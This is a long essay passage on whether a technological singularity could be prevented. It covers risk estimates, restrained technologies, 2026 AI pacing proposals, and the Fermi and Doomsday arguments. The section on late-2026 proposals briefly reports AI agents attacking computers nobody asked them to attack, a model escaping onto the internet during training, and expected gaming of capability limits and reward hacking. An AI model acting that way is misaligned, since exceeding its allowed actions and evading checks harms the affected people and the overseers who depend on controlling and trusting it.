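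But every collapse in the historical record was local, as Bostrom points out. Other advanced societies always survived, as Constantinople, Persia and China did when the western Roman Empire fell. We therefore can't use the record to estimate how likely a global collapse is, or how long it would take to recover from one. Even with help from surviving societies, local recovery could be very slow. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people at its height and did not have a million again until about 1930.

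The Black Death is better evidence of what happens when a disaster kills people over a very wide area. It killed at least a third of Europe's population, yet Vinge found that it caused barely a dip in his graph of technology against population. But unlike a nuclear war, the plague left fields, buildings and tools intact.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) warned that a civilization might never rebuild after a collapse because it would already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, although surviving records would help. Seven years later he was more optimistic, and found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but never recover from.

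Arithmetic supports the later view. If a pandemic killed 95 per cent of people, about 400 million would remain, twice Bostrom's figure for the world's population in the year 1. At 1 per cent growth a year, the population would return to 8 billion in 300 years. People could salvage steel and copper from ruined cities, but cheap fuel would be harder to replace, and advanced chips harder still. Vinge warned in 2005 that semiconductors had become a single point of failure because so much else depends on them.

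Most collapses would therefore probably delay a singularity by centuries without ruling it out. This conclusion is based more on reasoning than on experience, since we have only one global civilization to observe. Vinge wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth partly for this reason. They would make humanity safer and, over thousands of years, give people many separate histories to compare.

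### Estimates of catastrophe

The early estimates were the judgements of individual scholars. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent. He relied partly on the Doomsday argument, a disputed inference from our place in human history. In 2002 Bostrom, who set no time limit, wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

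In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of surviving the century. Bostrom reports this as the chance that humanity will survive, but civilisation could fall without humans dying out. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions a one-in-two estimate, presumably Rees's, and describes it as a risk of civilizational collapse.

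In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. He gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing one, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He studied the evidence on each risk but chose the numbers by judgement, and warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow.

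Natural disasters are an exception, because humans have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each century, we would have had only a 14 per cent chance of lasting this long. Our survival is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. It also doesn't apply to the risks from engineered viruses or AI.

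Forecasting tournaments were meant to improve on individual judgement. They normally reward accuracy, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on existential risk comes too slowly for this. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead rewarded participants on distant questions for how well they predicted other participants' answers. About half of the 169 participants were experts and half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions.

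Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's overall results, and a post by Hadshar and the institute gives more detail on AI. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
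| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The last two rows use forecasts from experts on the risk in question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

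Selection bias may have inflated some of these figures. Bostrom admitted that scholars who expect disaster are more likely to write books about it. In the tournament, 42 per cent of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and the movement has a strong interest in existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

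Ranking many threats adds another bias. Suppose ten threats each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster's estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The forecaster will probably have greatly overestimated the threat that ranks highest.

The estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. Experts probably have firmer views, but they still disagree widely. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a spread that a median doesn't show.

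The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6 per cent. This counts against low estimates of AI risk that assumed slow progress. But accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to participants' beliefs about extinction, so the scores don't show whose long-term estimates to trust.

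In his 2024 update, Ord gave the direction of each change in risk but no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and research had made extreme warming look less likely. For pandemics, he weighed much faster vaccine development against AI that could help people make biological weapons. For AI, he was encouraged that language models learn so much about human values, but worried that the largest companies were now racing one another.

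### Disasters that prevent a singularity and disasters that follow one

These totals combine nuclear wars and pandemics that could prevent a singularity with cases in which a superintelligent machine kills everyone. In the latter cases, Good's intelligence explosion would already have happened, so none of the totals is the chance that a disaster will prevent a singularity.

Bostrom's 2002 classification partly separates these outcomes. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity realises very little of what was possible, and in a "whimper", it gradually loses what people value. But his "bangs", or sudden extinctions, include both nuclear war and a badly programmed superintelligence.

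If the risks are independent, removing Ord's 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI reduces his total from 1 in 6 to about 7 per cent. Doing the same with the superforecasters' medians leaves about a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Both results are approximate, because Ord's category of unaligned AI may include a gradual transfer of power to machines that never become superintelligent, and some engineered pandemics might be possible only after an intelligence explosion.

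The tournament's higher figures for catastrophe don't measure the chance that a singularity is prevented either. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive, and research might resume within years. The effect on AI would depend a lot on where the disaster struck. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could set AI back further than a much deadlier disaster elsewhere.

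A forecaster may put the risk from AI near zero either because they think superintelligence will be safe or because they think it will never arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, compared with the 0.225 per cent they had given for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but the gap suggests that much of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubting that such AI would exist by 2070.

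## Cases of technology held back, and whether AI could be

People could also deliberately prevent a singularity, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters. Governments have already held back several technologies that worked or nearly worked.

### Four restrained technologies

Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against cloning people, and dozens of countries have since banned it. The UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration is not binding, and the United States still has no federal law on human cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person in almost thirty years. Technical difficulty helped prevent it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team that cloned macaques in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two living infants. A doctor who tried this with people would have to accept many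 miscarriages, and perhaps sick children, for something very few people want.

Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China then made the practice a crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it and that none expressly allowed it. Restraint failed in He's case, but as far as anyone knows, no other children have been born from edited embryos. The restraint may be weakening, though. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

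Some countries gave up nuclear power even though it worked well and made money. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 50.5 per cent of voters chose never to switch it on. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum. Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Each ban was complete within the country, because a power station is too big to hide, but had little effect elsewhere. China kept building reactors, and the world's nuclear plants produced a record amount of electricity in 2024.

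Biological weapons are the least encouraging case. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention now has almost 190 members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments have obeyed the ban on use much better than the ban on development, and none has openly used such weapons since the Second World War.

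### Which conditions AI meets

| | Few producers | Activity easy to see | Weak incentive to proceed | Shared aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No, many fertility clinics have most of the skills | Not before a birth | Yes | Very wide |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Not before a birth | Yes, though investors have begun to take an interest | Wide, perhaps weakening |
| Nuclear power in Austria, Italy and Germany | Yes | Yes | No, but other fuels can replace it | Strong in some countries only |
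| Biological weapons | Yes, mostly governments | No | Yes for companies, less so for armies | Very wide |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Data centres are, the work inside them isn't | No | Much worry, little revulsion |

Weak incentives seem to have mattered most. Thousands of clinics could attempt cloning or gene editing, but hardly any have tried, because it offers little money or power. Nuclear power was valuable, but Germany could burn gas and coal instead, and French reactors gave France no leverage over Germany.

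The financial incentive to build AI is strong. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was selling about $50 billion of services a year by late November. Four of its contracts for computing power commit it to pay about $710 billion over several years, about 14 times those annual sales. A company with commitments that large can't easily pause.

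The small number of producers favours restraint more than any other condition. Two American companies lead the field, and both depend on huge numbers of scarce chips. But this advantage won't last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a pooled estimate that training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 1,000 in five years and about 10 in ten years. Limits based on computing power already fail to cover many models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's law on frontier AI.

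As for aversion, an AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. Worry of this kind can move legislators, but unlike the revulsion against cloning, which left cloners with no customers, it hasn't stopped people from using AI.

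Restraining AI would also require stricter compliance than restraining the other four technologies. When He Jiankui broke the rule against heritable gene editing, three children were born, but if even one laboratory broke a ban on superintelligence and succeeded, the ban might no longer serve any purpose.

### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 the people running the leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Six days after Pachocki's statement, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: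 AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him the same day.

Governments were less willing. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September six technology executives signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but nobody can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating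 ambition*.

The companies did slow down a little voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them got onto the internet during training, and Anthropic put off its next big training run by at least six weeks.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A low enough limit would rule out superintelligence, and therefore a singularity in the core sense, for as long as it held. But Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman thinks the limits could rise as safety methods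 and human abilities improve. Infobae also criticises the proposal for not including a numerical limit, a deadline or anyone to judge compliance.

One candidate yardstick for AI is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. It was about 0.99 for the model behind the first ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the models that now do original mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, all the progress from the first ChatGPT to those models corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand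 which abilities would appear at which values.

Perplexity is also an odd measure to use for limiting how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models, so AI passed us on this measure years ago.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that companies need shared measures, but objected mainly that the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. In his figures, as reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A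 limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easy gaming could be with the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it treats every word with a Z as impossible, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that comparing companies is hard even if everyone is honest, since the score depends on how each company splits text into pieces. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit as a first step, because a flawed standard can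 be amended. That seems right for a measure meant to achieve a delay of months, but the limit would be far too easy to get round to serve as the basis of a lasting ban.

Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work on site, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Amodei has suggested this wait might last 60 to 90 days.

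International efforts have been weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, though members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not agreed on inspectors in half a century.

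### The competition argument

Vinge argued in 1993 that governments could not prevent a singularity even if all of them were terrified of it. He reasoned that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Noahpinion quotes this passage and suggests that frightened governments could slow AI down but not stop it.

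Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI admits that it lost ground because of its September pause. A rule that bound every company would remove that disadvantage, but companies that agree on one privately risk breaking competition law. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company within a week of Amodei's essay. Legislation would solve this within one country.

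Between countries, the argument depends on what the rival would do if the leader slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would slow too, because much of their progress comes from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, buy practice data months later at a fraction of the price, and copy proven methods. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power. These figures are rough, and the larger one comes mostly from a calculation about chips. But if they are even half right, the United States could slow down for some time and keep its lead. It could not stop altogether, because Chinese companies would eventually catch up.

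Politicians may refuse to slow down even if the US is ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels sufficient, politicians can always argue that the US must get further ahead before it slows down.

Another reply to Vinge is that winning may be worthless. Suppose a government values being first at 1, losing control of the machine at −10, and a mutual agreement not to build at 0. Racing then beats the agreement only if the chance of losing control is below 1 in 11. Above that, each side does best by abstaining as long as the other does, so the difficulty is trusting the other side rather than resisting the desire to win. But both governments have to believe the danger is that high and be able to check on each other, and Trump's remark suggests that he,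 at least, thinks the race is worth winning.

Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons shows that a great power can give up a weapon during an arms race without waiting for its rival. He could do this because nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. A country that gave up superintelligence would have no obvious deterrent to rely on instead.

### Delay and permanent prevention

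Almost every proposal in 2026 for holding AI back would delay a singularity, and perhaps make it safer, but not prevent it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and hopes to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research. Those who want a pause, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (as reported by thezvi), want it to last until alignment and security are much better.

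A delay can change how an intelligence explosion unfolds as well as when it happens. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to work on its successor, there could be at most four to six generations a year. Ord's result about generation times implies that this would rule out a singularity in the strict sense. An intelligence explosion would still be possible, because each generation could be a large step.

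Delays also tend to make later progress faster. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies may not train better models but may keep looking for better methods, they will build up a stock of unused discoveries. The first company to break or leave the agreement can then catch up very quickly. They therefore want to limit research on training methods too, but such research is much harder to observe than a data centre.

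Permanent prevention would need to do this everywhere, through every change of government and every war, while the necessary hardware shrank towards a size that fits in a cupboard. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. The four historical cases cannot show that restraint lasts that long, since the oldest began in 1969.

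A temporary ban might become permanent if a frightening event while it was in force turned worry into lasting aversion. Chernobyl had this effect on Italian attitudes to nuclear power, and about 80 per cent of voters in the 1987 referendum voted against it. But in 2025 the Italian government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back.

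## What the silent sky and our place in history suggest

We know of only one technological civilization, so we can't count how many reach a singularity. Two arguments instead use facts about our own position as evidence. The Great Filter argument is based on the fact that we see no other civilizations, and the Doomsday argument on the number of people born before us.

### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and some of its planets are billions of years older than Earth. Even if intelligent life is uncommon, some of it should have had time to reach us. Yet we have found no sign of aliens, a conflict that astronomers call the Fermi paradox.

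The size of the galaxy doesn't resolve the paradox. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) imagines AI-controlled probes that land on a planet, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onwards. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Supposing that most civilizations prefer to stay at home doesn't help much either, because a single exception could fill the galaxy.

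Hanson (1998) concluded in *The Great Filter* that at least one step between dead matter and an expanding civilization must be extremely improbable. His steps include the first reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, and the move from our present stage to colonizing space. The Great Filter is the combined improbability of all the steps. It must be enormous, because the observable universe contains about 10²² stars and we see no sign of an expanding civilization among them. Hanson estimated that eleven steps could explain this silence if the chance of passing each averaged 1 per cent.

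If the hardest steps are behind us, we have been very lucky, and the silence is no reason to worry about the future. If they are ahead, almost every civilization at our stage fails to expand, and ours probably will too. Bostrom therefore hopes Mars is sterile. If life had started there independently, it would have to start fairly easily, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead.

Life's early appearance on Earth is only weak evidence that the first step is easy. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the 10-hour lock and the 100-hour lock each take about 14 minutes on average. Everyone who asks how long life took to begin lives on a planet where every step succeeded in time, so life could have started early here even if the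 first step almost always fails.

### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

Estimates of the number of civilizations usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that have planets, life, intelligence and detectable technology, and by the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from entering a single best guess for each factor.

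"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with nine factors that are multiplied together to give a star's chance of producing a civilization. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of having none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies make up for the many empty ones.

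Using realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking the silence into account. Including it raises the figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the universe, depending on which observations they use. The silence lowers their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers their median estimate of how long civilizations last by about half at most. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

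This result depends on how little we know about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues allow for an uncertainty of some 200 orders of magnitude, which biologists could dispute. But their conclusion holds unless the uncertainty about the early steps shrinks to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars could shrink it that far, and the silence would then be a much more serious warning.

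The silence may not even show that expanding civilizations are rare. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humans appeared so early. Most stars will burn far longer than the Sun, and a planet with more time is much more likely to complete a series of hard steps, so most civilizations should arise long after ours. The paper suggests that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization can arise in empty space only if it arises early.

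Hanson and colleagues fit this model to the available data and estimate that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and spread at more than half the speed of light. In the model, we don't see them because a civilization spreading that fast arrives soon after its light does. In most places from which we could have seen one, it would have taken over before we evolved. Our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

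Under the model, it is hard to be optimistic about both humanity's future and finding aliens nearby. In its middle scenario, we should expect another civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilizations stay small for each one that expands. The evidence for the model is indirect, though. If planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, it is much less unusual that we appeared this early, so there is less for the model to explain.

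### Whether a singularity could be the filter

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI ends almost every civilization. Because AI advances faster than spaceflight, Garrett expects superintelligence to arrive before a civilization has settled other planets. Civilizations would then be detectable for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, the galaxy would contain only one or two detectable civilizations at any time, which is consistent with our having found none.

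Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival powers put AI in charge of weapons, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys people and machines alike. This would leave the sky silent, and if it happened before any superintelligence existed, it would also prevent a singularity. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers. The machines would survive, and Garrett notes that they would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Anyone who explains the silence this way would also have to explain why none of them did.

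A lack of energy is unlikely to be what stops civilizations from expanding through space. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about what a large nuclear reactor generates in half a day. Ivliev therefore thinks that whatever stops civilizations does so before they have self-extending, AI-run industry in space. He also expects such industry to spread quietly, through small probes. If he is right, the silence is weaker evidence that nobody has expanded, since astronomers could easily have missed a small probe in the asteroid belt.

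Other writers suggest that machines would not want to expand. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance, and John Smart's proposal that advanced civilizations turn inward, towards ever denser computing. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that falling birth rates end civilizations and that their machines, which never become conscious, then stop working. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as bacteria do.

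These explanations have to hold for nearly every civilization. If a thousand civilizations arose in the galaxy and 99 per cent of them destroyed themselves or stayed at home, ten would still expand. Temporary setbacks can't explain the silence either because, as Bostrom points out, a civilization that collapsed a thousand times before succeeding could still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

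One possible explanation for the silent sky is a limit on technology that affects every civilization. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology levels off without another leap as large as electricity, and says that a singularity may not occur. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) similarly proposes that no civilization can sustain exponential growth. Corbet supposes that the galaxy contains perhaps 100,000 civilizations, and that none explores it fully because they lose interest or are wary of their own probes. He admits that the weakest part of his case may be the assumption that none of them sends out self-replicating probes. He also assumes that we are not special, which our existence alone can't show.

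| Explanation of the silence | What it implies about a singularity |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life almost never arises | Nothing |
| Civilizations destroy themselves, along with their machines | Ours will probably do the same, so a singularity is unlikely or short-lived |
| Technology levels off not far above our level | It never happens |
| Machines replace their makers but stay at home or out of sight | It may be common |
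| Expanding civilizations exist but haven't reached us | Nothing prevents it everywhere |

The silence therefore supports extinction, permanent collapse and a low plateau more than it supports a machine takeover. But the support for all of them is weak, because the rarity of life would explain the silence just as well.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument needs no assumptions about aliens. According to *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but didn't publish it. John Leslie first published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Carter and Leslie's version assumes that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. The group is called your reference class, and here it is every human who will ever live.

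About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you initially think the two equally likely. A random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having your place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it is 200 trillion. Your place is therefore 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total, so the odds move from even to 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Even if you had given the smaller total only a 1 per cent chance, you should now give it 91 per cent.

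This is less urgent than the argument's name suggests. If 200 billion people are born in total, another 100 billion are still to come. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that would take about 770 years, and a singularity could easily happen in that time.

Gott used time instead of births. If we live at a random moment in our species' history, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in neither the first nor the last 2.5 per cent of it. Our future should then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as our past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years, which is too wide a range to help forecast this century. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott also concluded that we are unlikely to colonize the galaxy. That would limit what could follow a singularity, but wouldn't prevent one.

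### Whether existing is evidence

The best-known reply adds a second rule, the self-indication assumption, under which your existence favors a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. A total of 200 trillion people gives you 1,000 times as many chances to exist as a total of 200 billion. This exactly cancels the factor of 1,000 from your birth rank, so the odds return to even.

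Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends the rule with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. You are in one of the first ten rooms. If you were certain to exist either way, you should now be 99 per cent sure of heads. But if you were one of many possible people who might not have been created, tails made your existence a hundred times as likely, so the chance of heads is still a half. Olum thinks the second case applies to us, because no particular person had to exist.

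He also shows that the Doomsday argument has bizarre consequences without the self-indication assumption. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, and we firmly commit to colonizing space if it does, which would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000. An explosion would then make our early birth ranks very unusual, so the Doomsday argument would lower its probability to about 0.9 per cent just because we had made a plan.

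If two cosmological theories fit every measurement equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the self-indication assumption makes us almost certain of that one before anyone runs a test. Philosophers call this strange consequence the presumptuous philosopher problem. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the Doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, since it makes us very confident about a distant future nobody has observed. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for the self-indication assumption and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

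People who use the self-indication assumption to escape the Doomsday argument also have more reason to fear the Great Filter. Suppose that either one civilization in our galaxy reaches our stage and will probably expand, or a million do and practically none expand. Both possibilities fit the silence, but the assumption multiplies the odds of the second by about a million. Hanson and colleagues note that it favours larger numbers of civilizations that never expand. It also weakens the reply from Sandberg and colleagues, because it makes scenarios in which life is rare less probable. The filter ahead might still be something other than extinction, such as machines that don't expand into space.

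Simpson (2016) claims in *Apocalypse Now?* that a reformulated Doomsday argument holds whichever assumption we adopt. The argument puts the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over a century.

The dispute continues partly because people disagree about what the evidence is. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Radford Neal takes the evidence to be that someone with exactly your memories exists. Your birth rank then only rules out totals smaller than itself, so there is no Doomsday effect. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) add the fact that you are that person, out of everyone you might have been. This restores the penalty for large totals, and they accept the Doomsday argument while rejecting the self-indication assumption. They regard the penalty as modest, and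 strong independent evidence about the future could outweigh it.

### Who counts as an observer

The Doomsday argument's implications for a singularity depend on whether machines belong to the reference class. If only biological humans count, a singularity could fulfill the prediction of a small total number of humans, because machines or posthumans could replace us. If machine minds count too, the argument is evidence against any future that contains trillions of them, including many of the futures people expect after a singularity.

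Olum considers it a defect that the answer can depend on such a choice. In a variant of his coin toss, the extra rooms contain chimpanzees. Your estimate of how the coin landed then depends on whether you could have been a chimpanzee, even though you know you aren't one. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice makes no difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. We can run one calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the genus *Homo*, each with its own total and birth rank.

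You could use the same method to make separate calculations for humans alone and for humans and machines together. But the second would require you to treat yourself as randomly chosen from minds that may be nothing like yours. Bostrom's simulation argument avoids this difficulty with a weaker indifference principle, which applies only to observers who have no evidence about which of them they are.

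## The simulation argument and what it implies about a posthuman future

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization like ours reaches a posthuman stage, almost none that does runs many detailed simulations of its own past, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. A posthuman civilization would have most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible. If civilizations often reached that stage and ran many such simulations, most people with experiences like ours would live inside them, and we would probably be among them.

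The simulation argument challenges a common picture of the future, in which we live in the original history of the world and our descendants will have vast computing power and use it as they like. People who hold that picture usually deny all three of the argument's alternatives, but the argument's conclusion is that at least one of them is true.

### Conscious programs and what they would cost

Bostrom defines an ancestor-simulation as a simulation of the whole mental history of a civilization's ancestors, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. A video game set in ancient Rome isn't one, because its characters aren't conscious.

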